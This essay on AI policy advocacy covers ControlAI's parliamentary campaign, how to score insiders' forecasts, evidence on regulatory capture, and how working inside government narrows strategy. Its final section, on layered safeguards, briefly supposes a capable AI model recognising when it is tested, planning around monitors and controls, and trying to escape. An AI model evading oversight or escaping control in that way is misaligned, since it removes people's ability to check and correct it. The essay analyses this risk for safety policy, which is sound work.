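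The campaign has produced more than signatures, though. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* credits it with prompting two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 a group of MPs from several parties proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which the House had not yet considered in early May. Alfour aims for a series of public political acts, each harder than the last. That is a reasonable way to measure progress, but so far the campaign has tested the staffers' prediction only on the easier acts.

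A desk researcher might have forecast better than the staffers by looking at earlier campaigns. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight of them. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to reach 246 parliamentarians. These records would have suggested that a persistent campaign can collect dozens of names. lgonza and the co-author chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, most of which had a familiar cause. The record of all such campaigns is surely less encouraging, but it would hardly have supported a forecast of zero.

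People may also remember only the warnings that proved wrong. A campaign that followed good advice to drop an unpopular phrase would have nothing to report, and one that ignored the advice and collapsed would be unlikely to publish an account. Working out how often parliamentary staff are right about wording would require a record of all their warnings.

García Martínez believes that she became better at briefing through repetition. She keeps about 80% of her pitch the same and uses the rest to try out new examples. Since parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, she ignores compliments and watches for actions, such as signing, introducing a colleague or offering to host an event. This feedback is much better than what most policy advisers get, because it is prompt and a signature is hard to misread.

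The results are consistent with her having learned something. By May 2025, about one in three lawmakers had signed after a meeting. A year later, the rate for the whole campaign was 48.5%, according to lgonza. If both figures count signatures in the same way, the rate in the second year must have been above 48.5%. But García Martínez also says that signing became easier once 40 or 50 colleagues had done it, and that AI was causing more visible harm by then. These changes might have raised the rate even if she had learned nothing.

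### A test for AI policy

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test of what insiders know, which would be to collect dated forecasts from embedded practitioners and desk researchers and score them against what happens. The questions would need clear answers, such as whether a certain House committee will vote on a chatbot bill before 30 June, whether CAISI will publish an evaluation of a new frontier model by the end of the quarter, or whether the subcommittee's chair will cosponsor a bill within 60 days of its introduction. Asking about both individuals and institutions would show whether insiders know individuals better than they know institutions.

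The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a bill an 80% chance of passing scores 0.04 if it passes and 0.64 if it fails. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster with any useful knowledge should score lower than that over many questions.

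A study comparing insiders' forecasts with desk researchers' would need many questions. If insiders averaged 0.15 and desk researchers 0.18, and the difference between them typically varied by about 0.15 from one question to the next, the study would need roughly 200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Major AI statutes are far too rare to supply that many, but committee votes, agency deadlines and cosponsorships are common enough. The intelligence comparison also shows that the organisers should combine each group's forecasts in the same way, because otherwise any gap they find may come from the method of combining them.

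Feasibility depends on what would happen if someone tried, so some questions should be conditional, such as "if a senator offers this amendment in committee, will it pass?" The organisers would drop such a question if nobody offered the amendment. They should also score staff separately on decisions their own office controls. A staffer who sets the committee's agenda can forecast it perfectly, which is real inside knowledge but reveals little about how well the staffer predicts other people's decisions.

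A third group, desk researchers who read a one-page memo from an insider that included probabilities before making their forecasts, could show whether insiders can pass on their knowledge. If this group did as well as the insiders, that would support the weak version of the claim, that outsiders can catch up. If it did no better than researchers without the memo, while the insiders were clearly ahead, the strong version would look more plausible.

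Many congressional offices do not let staff answer surveys, so a campaign might find it easier to run a small version first. Before each briefing, ControlAI could ask three people to estimate the chance that the lawmaker will sign: the adviser giving the briefing, a former parliamentary staffer, and a desk researcher who has only the lawmaker's voting record and speeches. The campaign had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026, so three forecasts before each would have produced about 480 scored predictions.

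## Whether working inside shifts loyalties: evidence on capture

Scored forecasts would show whether embedded practitioners know more than desk researchers, but not whose interests they use that knowledge to serve. A staffer could predict every committee vote and still have adopted the industry's goals. Economists have studied whether this happens to public officials, though they have much better data on patents and accounting fraud than exist on AI.

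### Three ways to bend one decision

Suppose an evaluator at a government AI institute tests how much a new model helps with cyberattacks. The result is ambiguous, and the evaluator has to decide whether to call it a pass.

The evaluator may hope to work for the lab one day. The lab pays far more than the government, and a reputation for being difficult might hurt the evaluator's chances of being hired.

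The evaluator may also depend on the lab for information. Perhaps the lab's staff explained the odd results and suggested what score should count as dangerous. More generally, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from people who have it, and in AI those people mostly work for companies with a stake in the answer. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian research institute Mila, gives an example from aviation. Boeing lobbied for decades for the right to certify its own aircraft, and self-certification contributed to the 737 MAX disasters.

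The third route is cultural capture, which the law professor James Kwak used to help explain why American regulators went easy on banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators may see people in the industry as part of their own group, look up to them, or know them socially. An evaluator who went to graduate school with half the lab's safety team may simply find the team's explanation convincing. ProMarket suggests how this could work at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The agency's lawyers deal constantly with lawyers who defend companies and dislike class actions by investors, but rarely meet the lawyers who bring them. They could pick up the dislike without anyone trying to persuade them.

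Any of these routes could lead the evaluator to call the result a pass, and that might also be the correct decision, so researchers cannot detect capture from one decision. They need many similar decisions, or good evidence of how officials reached them.

### What studies of AI policy have found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them American, in January and February 2024. The researchers count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that goes against the public interest. This definition is hard to apply to AI because the interviewees named 14 different goals that regulation should serve.

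The researchers showed interviewees a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. In 15 interviews the experts chose agenda-setting, which means steering what officials discuss and which solutions they consider. In 13 they chose advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. In ten they chose academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding and access to computing power, and in nine they chose information management, such as withholding details of what went into a model.

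A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds" and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An embedded practitioner with technical training may be better at technical arguments than most staffers, but could also be more willing to have them when the real disagreement is about who should bear a risk.

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. None said regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak says they identified with finance. Seven were concerned about status, and one of them said elected officials want to be close to the "cool tech CEO".

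These results are a useful list of things to look for, but the counts are a poor guide to how common each one is. The sample was not random, and the list may have prompted some answers. Only two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, and none was with anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. People may also be slow to notice cultural capture, especially their own. In early 2024, the United States also had little AI regulation for companies to weaken.

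Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They sorted companies' and governments' tactics into 27 mechanisms, looked for these in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. But they say they did not measure how far capture occurs or whether the tactics changed any regulation.

The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from their own collection but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. Companies surely lobby more often than the Reuters articles mention, so the counts partly measure what journalists choose to report. Two researchers labelled each article separately, and on 35 of the 100 their labels had no mechanism in common until they discussed it. The definition is also broad enough that a company that disregards copyright law counts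 as an instance even if it never influenced an official.

Ten of the instances involved the revolving door: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials held a stake in a company while in office. A well-known French case is Cédric O, a former digital minister who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned him. He had lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements, but he did so after leaving office, so the lobbying doesn't show whether the prospect of such work affected what he did as a minister.

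*Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies can accuse regulators of capture to block regulation they dislike. Records of what officials decided are therefore better evidence of capture than how often people complain about it.

### Patents for a future employer

The clearest evidence that a future job can influence an official's decisions comes from the US patent office. Examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for better-paid work at the law firms that file applications for inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

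Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally have approved 60 of a firm's 100 applications would instead have approved about 68 to 71. The comparison accounts for some examiners being more generous than others and some firms filing better applications. Within each specialist unit, applications go to examiners more or less at random, so examiners could not pick the easy ones.

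Firms might just hire examiners who were pleasant to deal with, as Chicago Booth points out. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that an examiner might have hoped to join. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to work later, while examiners who stayed at the patent office were not. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

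The additional patents also seem to have been worse. Other inventors cited a patent 21% to 27% less often if the examiner had granted it to a future employer. An unspoken understanding between the examiner and the firm would produce the same pattern even without a deal.

### Tough prosecutors and busy aides

The SEC's trial lawyers also often move to private law firms, but the evidence about them points mostly against capture. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% had left for private law firms. It measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

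Overall, the lawyers who left for private firms had been no more lenient than the others, and when their cases led to damages, the amounts were larger. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been especially tough. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this specialisation had won damages about 28% higher than those who joined a firm in the middle of the range. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to name the chief executive.

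However, among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, enforcement was weaker on some measures if they worked in Washington or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff. Contacts are presumably most valuable in those cases, so the usual worry about the revolving door may be justified there.

The study covers only what happened after the SEC had filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do more by never bringing the case, and the SEC does not publish the cases it drops. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight raised this objection in The New York Times, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to address the problem by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop. They found no sign of leniency in those cases,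 which is reassuring but indirect evidence. In 2019, Cox and Thomas's *Revolving Elites* still judged the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

Evidence from Congress is closer to AI policy. *Exit Strategy* (Shepherd and You, 2019) identified 4,520 congressional staffers who later became lobbyists and examined the offices they had worked in between 2001 and 2014. House members who employed future lobbyists sponsored more bills, and their bills advanced further. Productivity rose further in the last term of staffers who could choose when to leave, but not when the member had died, lost an election or otherwise left unexpectedly. This suggests that staffers who planned to leave were showing off their skills.

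The size of this effect is doubtful. Shepherd and You say that an increase of one standard deviation in future lobbyists, or 0.34, goes with a 20% rise in a member's effectiveness score. But they analysed the logarithm of the score, so their coefficient of 0.0317 implies a much smaller rise:

e^(0.0317 × 0.34) − 1 ≈ 0.011, or about 1%

House offices that employed future lobbyists sponsored more bills on health, the environment and domestic commerce in particular, areas where the lobbying industry has many clients. Offices whose staff later joined lobbying firms also had more contact with such firms, mostly through those staff members. In the Senate, Shepherd and You found no effect on bills and a smaller effect on contact with lobbying firms.

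An aide who hopes to lobby for technology companies might therefore work hard on AI bills and neglect, say, unemployment insurance. The companies could benefit from this attention even if the aide did them no favours. But Shepherd and You could observe only what whole offices did, so they cannot say which bills a particular aide worked on.

### Why the findings differ

The effect depends partly on what the next employer wants. If a law firm wants someone who understands the SEC's rules and can win cases, an SEC lawyer can impress it by being a formidable opponent. But if it wants someone who can influence former colleagues, the lawyer has more reason to go easy. The patent firms may have valued skill too, but examiners could also do them a direct favour with every application.

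The level of scrutiny also matters. Judges and reporters pay attention to a lawsuit against a large company, whereas an examiner makes hundreds of small decisions that supervisors mostly approve with little review.

The studies also made different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with one another, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, so an official could look tough in one study and captured in the other. Suppose an SEC lawyer usually wins $10 million in damages, when colleagues win $8 million in similar cases, but accepts $9 million when a law firm the lawyer hopes to join represents the defendant. This lawyer is tougher than colleagues but still does that firm a favour worth $1 million.

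An evaluator at CAISI could face both kinds of incentive. A lab may want to hire someone who finds dangerous flaws that its own staff missed, so publishing a thorough evaluation would help the evaluator get a job there. But privately deciding whether an ambiguous result counts as a pass is more like granting a patent, especially if nobody else checks the decision.

The hope of a later job might also encourage officials to write complicated rules, which make their own knowledge more valuable, rather than weak ones. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* finds that firms appoint 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators after the rules they face tighten substantially. An expert at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after".

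Some people have already moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic that year. While she ran it, the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that then vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office.

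These facts don't show why either of them took the job or whether it affected any earlier decision. To find out whether such moves affect decisions, a researcher would need to know when job talks began and compare how the official treated the future employer and other labs. There are probably too few senior AI officials for a study like the one on patents, but junior staff at an institute that tests dozens of models a year might eventually make enough decisions for one.

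### Changing people or choosing them

Officials might share an industry's views because they already held them when they were hired. Suppose 70% of an agency's staff oppose licensing frontier models, compared with 40% of desk researchers. If 65% of the agency's recruits already opposed it on their first day, recruitment accounts for about 25 points of the 30-point gap, and working there could have added only about five.

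The political scientist Liesbet Hooghe tried to separate these explanations in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005), using her 1996 and 2002 surveys of senior officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive. The officials strongly supported giving power to European institutions, but their political background at home and what they had done before joining explained their views better than their time at the Commission did.

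These were mostly career officials who had chosen to work for Europe. National civil servants on loan to the Commission are more like congressional fellows, because they stay for a few years and then usually return to their own governments. Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol studied current and former members of this group in *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008). While in Brussels, they tended to take on the outlook of the department they worked in, but little of this seemed to last after they left.

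Both studies suggest that short placements are less likely to convert people than critics fear, though neither is about loyalty to an industry. The second study does not rule out a different problem. Even if fellows see things as their office does for only one year, they may help write an AI bill during that year.

People can also bring loyalties with them. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the cases of some SEC lawyers who had previously worked at private firms and those of other SEC lawyers. The sample was small, with 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, but the result is some evidence against assuming that someone who moves from a lab to a government institute, as Jade Leung did, will go easy on the lab.

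First-hand accounts differ on whether working inside changes people's views. Stevens picked up his Whitehall colleagues' methods but not their views. Irving changed an important belief after leaving DeepMind for the British institute, and partly blamed the lab for the earlier one. If he is right, a workplace can shape people's views a good deal, and another workplace can undo that. But what looks like socialisation may also be learning. Someone who joins an agency wanting strict licensing and leaves doubting it may have absorbed the agency's caution, or may have seen that the agency had nobody to run a licensing scheme.

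### When a donor pays the salary

Fellowships raise a related worry because someone outside government pays the fellow. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed said that some government roles go unfilled unless a third party funds them, and companies can provide that funding. In 2023 Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were helping to fund staffers who worked on AI in Congress.

Foundations attract similar criticism. Horizon's early backers included Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics therefore worry that a donor with strong views about the dangers of AI, and some ties to the labs, can place like-minded people in the offices that will regulate those labs.

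Influence by a foundation would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, which counts only influence by industry. Von Knebel's definition is wider, covering any special interest that bends policy toward private goals. A foundation that wants to prevent catastrophes isn't seeking a profit, but it may still be wrong about what the public needs, and voters can't remove it.

The funder can influence a fellow without giving instructions. It can support programmes that attract people who already share its concerns, help pay for their training, and fund many of the think tanks where they might work next. The last of these most closely resembles the patent examiner's position, because a fellow who expects to apply to work at one of those think tanks has a reason not to embarrass its main donor.

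The best reply is that the fellow works for the host office, which decides whether to take the fellow and what work to assign. A senator who dislikes the fellow's advice can ignore it. Horizon has said that its funders do not choose its fellows or where they go. Without donors, many offices would depend more on what companies tell them.

This reply is convincing about direct control but much less so about selection, because an office can choose only among the candidates it sees. Disclosing the donor would not fix that, but several funders with different views, or a public fund, might. Neither critics nor supporters have shown whether fellows' advice differs from what the same people would have given on a government salary.

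Researchers who study capture also depend on donors. Donors to the lab where Birhane works include the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, and gifts to the research organisation RAND paid for the study by Wei and colleagues. Dismissing either study for that reason would be unfair, and the same standard should apply to fellows.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

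Cooling-off periods make contacts less valuable, but former officials can easily get round them. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis and could not appear before the agency for a year. According to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, he could still advise the firm's clients behind the scenes.

New restrictions may also push people out. The number of congressional staffers registering as lobbyists for the first time jumped in 2007, the year Congress tightened its rules. Shepherd and You think many left early to avoid the restrictions, though some were probably also preparing for a change of president. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not justify a waiting period, because it could deter talented people from joining the patent office and might make examiners work less hard. AI institutes already struggle to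 match industry pay, so a waiting period could make recruiting much harder for them.

A narrower rule would bar officials from handling decisions about a company once they start discussing a job with it. This would address the most obvious conflict with little burden. But examiners were also generous to firms they only *might* have joined, and the rule would not cover those cases.

Rotation gives officials less time to build a relationship with any one company. In a laboratory experiment Klaus Abbink published in 2004, participants playing officials took fewer bribes when they kept meeting new partners. Students playing a bribery game are very different from AI evaluators, though. Rotation also loses relational knowledge, and a small institute may have only one person who understands a particular test. The institute might do better to keep that person and have a colleague from another team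 review close decisions.

Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough to curb industry influence, but it does make capture easier to study. Shepherd and You could count meetings between staffers and lobbying firms only because lobbyists for foreign governments must report each contact. Domestic lobbyists, including those for AI companies, do not have to. Officials can also disclose their reasons for decisions. According to von Knebel, Peru's telecoms and energy regulators publish a list of comments on their proposals and explain why they accepted or rejected each one. If an AI agency did this, outsiders could check whether it treated a lab's comments more favorably than a university's.

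Independent technical staff would reduce an agency's dependence on what companies tell it. Von Knebel and Wei et al. both recommend building this expertise, but neither cites a trial showing that it prevents capture. The argument for it is still strong, because an agency that can run its own tests can at least find out when a company is wrong. Outside evaluators such as METR can help if labs give them access.

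More expertise does not always lead to stricter rules. The former staffer who spoke of "technical weeds" also said expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. Wei and colleagues treat this as a possible route for industry influence when companies pay for the experts. But an expert may also talk an office out of a bad proposal. Telling which has happened would require judging the proposal itself, preferably with advice from someone the industry does not pay.

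Three of these measures seem the easiest to defend because they need few resources and leave people free to move between jobs: a second reviewer for close decisions, a ban on handling a prospective employer's business, and published reasons for decisions. There is no good evidence from AI policy that any of them works, so an institute that adopts them should keep records that would show whether they do.

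### A study of fellows and near misses

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI policy fellows change their views more than similar people who stayed outside. Finalists who narrowly missed a place would be a good comparison group, and could also help to show how much fellows learn.

The survey should start before the finalists know who has won a place and end a year after the fellowship does. Suppose that during the fellowship, fellows' average support for licensing frontier models fell from 62 to 51 on a scale of 100, while near-miss applicants' support fell from 60 to 57. The best estimate of the effect of the year inside would be the difference between the two declines, an eight-point drop in support. The last round would show whether the change lasted after the fellows left, which it mostly did not for the national officials in Brussels.

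One year's fellows would be too few. If individual changes typically varied by about 20 points, a comparison of 35 fellows with 35 applicants who narrowly missed selection would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points. Four years of applicants, with 140 in each group, would lower that threshold to about seven points.

Separating capture from learning is harder, but comparing fellows in Republican and Democratic offices could help. If fellows learn that an idea is impractical, both groups should become more doubtful about it, but if they are absorbing their hosts' loyalties, the groups should move apart, towards the views of their own offices. Fellows partly choose their hosts, so the researchers would have to compare changes in fellows' views rather than the views themselves.

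An experiment within the survey could look for deference to industry more directly. Each person would rate several short policy memos, with copies of each memo randomly attributed to either a frontier lab or a consumer group. If fellows came to prefer the copies attributed to the lab during their year inside, and near-miss applicants did not, the memos' arguments could not explain the change.

Some near-miss applicants would take jobs at labs or in government anyway, so the researchers would have to track where everyone went. They should also work independently of the programme and its donors, and promise not to show individual answers to either. Otherwise, fellows who hope for another grant are unlikely to be frank about their funder.

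## Whether working inside narrows strategy

A fellow who completely resists capture can still end up considering fewer policies. Suppose someone who wants the government to license frontier models joins a Senate office. Two years later, the fellow still thinks licensing would be best but has stopped suggesting it or thinking about how it might pass. Cultural capture would have changed what the fellow wanted, but here only the options the fellow considers have changed, so second reviewers and rules about future employers would not help.

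Dropping an idea is often sensible. If the fellow dropped a licensing scheme after finding out that no agency could hire enough people to run it, that is ordinary learning. Narrowing is a problem when people stop considering an option that they have learned little about from experience.

### Why feedback favours small measures

The best-known explanation comes from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), which distinguishes exploitation, getting better at what an organisation already does, from exploration, looking for something new. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often go to someone else, so people do more exploitation. As they get better at it, they have even more reason to choose it again, and they can become so skilled at an inferior activity that they never seriously try a better one.

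An aide who gets an AI reporting requirement into the annual defence bill finds out within months whether it passed and knows whom to call next year, while one who spends those months on a licensing statute may leave before anyone votes on it. Lack of time worsens this narrowing, since a White House staffer with only five minutes per question, as Ball described, will tend to reuse an answer that worked before.

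Levinthal and March call this the success trap in *The Myopia of Learning* (1993). They add that people can get better at carrying out a strategy instead of asking whether it is the right one. Ford, for example, became so efficient at making the Model T that it had to shut its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A. Rapid turnover also leads decision-makers to give less weight to distant returns, which is a concern for fellows who stay only a year or two.

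March also simulated how an organisation learns from its members. Fifty simulated people held beliefs about 30 true-or-false questions, and the organisation had its own official beliefs. In each round, people adopted some of the official beliefs, while the official beliefs moved towards those of members who knew more. The organisation ended up knowing more when its members conformed slowly, because it could learn only from people who still disagreed with it.

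If Senate offices work the same way, a fellow who takes only a month to absorb the office's view of what is possible will be useful sooner but will teach the office less. But the simulation has no elections, bosses or deadlines, so it shows that quick conformity can make an organisation less knowledgeable, not how often this happens in government.

### Thirty failures in a row

Suppose an adviser can spend a year pushing for one of two measures. The modest one, perhaps a duty to report AI incidents, has a 60% chance of passing and is worth 1 unit of benefit. The large one, perhaps a licensing system, is worth 50. The modest measure has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the large one is the better bet if its chance of passing is above

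0.6 ÷ 50 = 1.2%

The adviser therefore needs to know whether the true chance is nearer 0.5% or 3%, and experience is very slow to settle that.

| True chance that the large measure passes | Expected value of one attempt | Chance that thirty attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 86% |
| 1.2% | 0.60 | 70% |
| 3% | 1.50 | 40% |

Thirty failures in a row would be 86% likely if each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, and 40% likely if it had a 3% chance, so they favour the lower figure by only about 2 to 1. An adviser who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now put the average chance at about 1.3%, which still slightly favours the large measure. Favouring the lower figure by 20 to 1 would take about 118 failures in a row, which at one attempt a year is longer than any career.

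Thirty failures would surely feel more conclusive than that, especially to someone who had watched about 18 of 30 modest measures pass. Levinthal and March expect experience to mislead people about rare events. Nuclear safety engineers tend to become overconfident because they almost never see a disaster, and scientists tend to underestimate their chances of making a major discovery because they almost never make one. Someone working on large AI laws is in the scientists' position and would tend to underestimate the chance of passing one.

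The example depends heavily on the large measure being worth 50. If it were worth only 10, it would need a 6% chance of passing to justify the push, and thirty straight failures would be fairly good evidence that its chance is lower, since a 6% chance would produce them only 16% of the time. A failed push can also use up favours that the adviser needs for other bills, and a badly designed licensing law could do harm if it passed. An adviser may learn a lot about these risks from working inside government, even when the experience reveals little about the chance of success.

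Past failures also become less relevant as politics changes. An adviser who failed to persuade Congress in 2023 was dealing with a rather different Congress from that of 2026. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie counted 40 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control over AI or artificial general intelligence by July 2026, up from a handful in early 2023.

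### Citations, signatures and plain speech

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have argued since at least 2025 about whether working inside narrows strategy. Segerie, whose organisation CeSIA mostly works with ministers' advisers, concedes to his critics that insiders work within the Overton window and that this may not be enough. He says that the insider climbs to a "local optimum" while the outsider aims for the global one. A local optimum is better than the options close to it, but there may be a better one further away.

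He replies that outsiders who want a moratorium on superintelligence sometimes neglect modest measures that could pass, such as transparency rules or mandatory incident reporting. That may well be true, but he doesn't estimate how likely the moratorium or the smaller measures are to pass, or how much good each would do, so his argument doesn't establish which deserves more effort. Advocates can also ask for both, unless they lack the staff or one request makes the other less credible.

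Segerie also reports that Gabriel Alfour objects to CeSIA using citations in official documents as its main measure of success. Alfour argues that officials mostly cite language they already found acceptable, so the citations may result from political changes that CeSIA did not cause. CeSIA's practice of pointing advisers to the same wording in other official texts gives his argument some support.

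But an acceptable idea can still go unused until someone suggests it. CeSIA says it helped add a question about whistleblowers to the OECD's questionnaire. That question was well within the Overton window, and might not be there if nobody had proposed it. So citations can be some evidence that an organisation added something, but they are poor evidence that it widened the range of measures officials would consider. An organisation that counts citations also has a reason to stick to sentences officials will find easy to copy.

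ControlAI faces a similar temptation. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about three full-time advisers collected its 125 British signatures in 16 months, or roughly one every four days. Such quick, frequent feedback makes people better at an activity whether or not it is the best one. The campaign could become very good at persuading lawmakers to sign its "extinction" statement while learning much less about how to pass a law. Alfour's plan to ask for progressively harder political acts should reduce that danger, provided the campaign gives up easy signatures when the harder acts need the time.

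Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. He thinks many policy advocates water down their message for no good reason. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) describes a dinner at which Soares urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. They went no further than suggesting, for example, that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were "much bigger than that" and included superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

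The guests had clearly misjudged that official. But Soares chose the story because it supports the argument, and people have less reason to retell dinners where speaking plainly did not work.

Soares's account of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, is more useful because it includes the opposing view. He says the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised the people drafting it to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for strong regulation. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the advice had been wrong and that a slightly milder bill might have become law.

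Soares concluded that the bill had been too mild to make sense. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI rules as a burden on an ordinary young industry, which he took as a sign that the real concern had not reached them. He asks why people who believed that everyone might die would propose annual reports. He acknowledges that both friends found support for what they already believed, so the evidence "didn't actually discriminate between our views".

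In 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder law from the same state senator, Scott Wiener, but that doesn't settle the question either. Supporters of modest bills can count the law as a success, while someone who agrees with Soares can answer that a transparency law leaves companies free to build superintelligence.

Soares has somewhat better evidence from requests for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, but added that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, although some praised it privately. Endorsing a book is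 also much easier than voting for a law that companies oppose.

Some advocates stay moderate on purpose, hoping to say what they really think once milder claims have shifted the Overton window. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* (2026) calls this "high-dimensional discourse chess" and argues against it. The plan requires someone to predict how political opinion will respond over several years, which insiders get very little practice doing.

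### Safeguards that may fail together

Segerie suggests that insiders and outsiders often disagree because they hold different beliefs about technical safety. Insiders tend to think that many imperfect safeguards will mostly be enough if governments and labs keep adding more, while outsiders tend to think the whole approach has to change. Engineers call the insiders' approach defence in depth, and often compare it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Segerie's main example is the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

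Suppose a lab tests a model before release, monitors it in use and limits what it can access, and each safeguard fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases.

If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and whatever defeats one always defeats the others, all three fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third add nothing. Even if a shared weakness defeats all three only 2% of the time and they otherwise fail independently, with each still failing 10% of the time overall, they fail together about 2% of the time, roughly 20 times the rate under full independence.

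Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven AI safety techniques with seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. For example, a company that refuses to accept slower or less capable models might skip several quite different safety measures. Their analysis was theoretical, and they call the question "by its very nature uncertain" because it concerns what would happen in new circumstances.

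Experiments provide some evidence about safeguards in which one AI model checks another's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs to solve 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance, and a majority vote of five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if failures had been independent. A mix of models still helped.

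*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. This measure exaggerates the models' similarity because, on each question, it subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

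A lab can use known attacks to test whether its safeguards tend to fail together. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three would fail in about one of 1,000 attacks. With the shared weakness in the example above, all three would fail in about 20. The lab cannot run that test on a system more capable than any it has built. Segerie worries that such a system might use the same abilities, such as recognising when someone is testing it, to plan around every safeguard.

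People who write AI rules get even less information than lab staff about whether safeguards would fail in the same circumstances. An adviser quickly learns whether an official text includes a new audit requirement, and can reasonably count that as a success, but may never learn whether the audit would fail when the existing safeguards do. After many years of adding requirements, an adviser could therefore become confident in defence in depth without testing the assumption it depends on, that safeguards fail independently.

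Segerie replies that audits, limits on deployment and liability rules fail for different reasons, so their failures should be only weakly correlated. He is less sure about technical safeguards, because people he respects think that monitoring a model's written reasoning and probing its internal workings fail together too often to justify multiplying their failure probabilities. His point about legal safeguards is plausible for ordinary mistakes. But a government that turned against AI regulation could weaken all three legal safeguards at once, much as a single weakness could defeat several technical ones.

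He also argues that some safeguards could make larger changes possible. For example, if a lab's controls caught a model trying to escape, the evidence might persuade politicians to go much further. Elsewhere, though, he doubts that such evidence would be clear enough to convince decision-makers.

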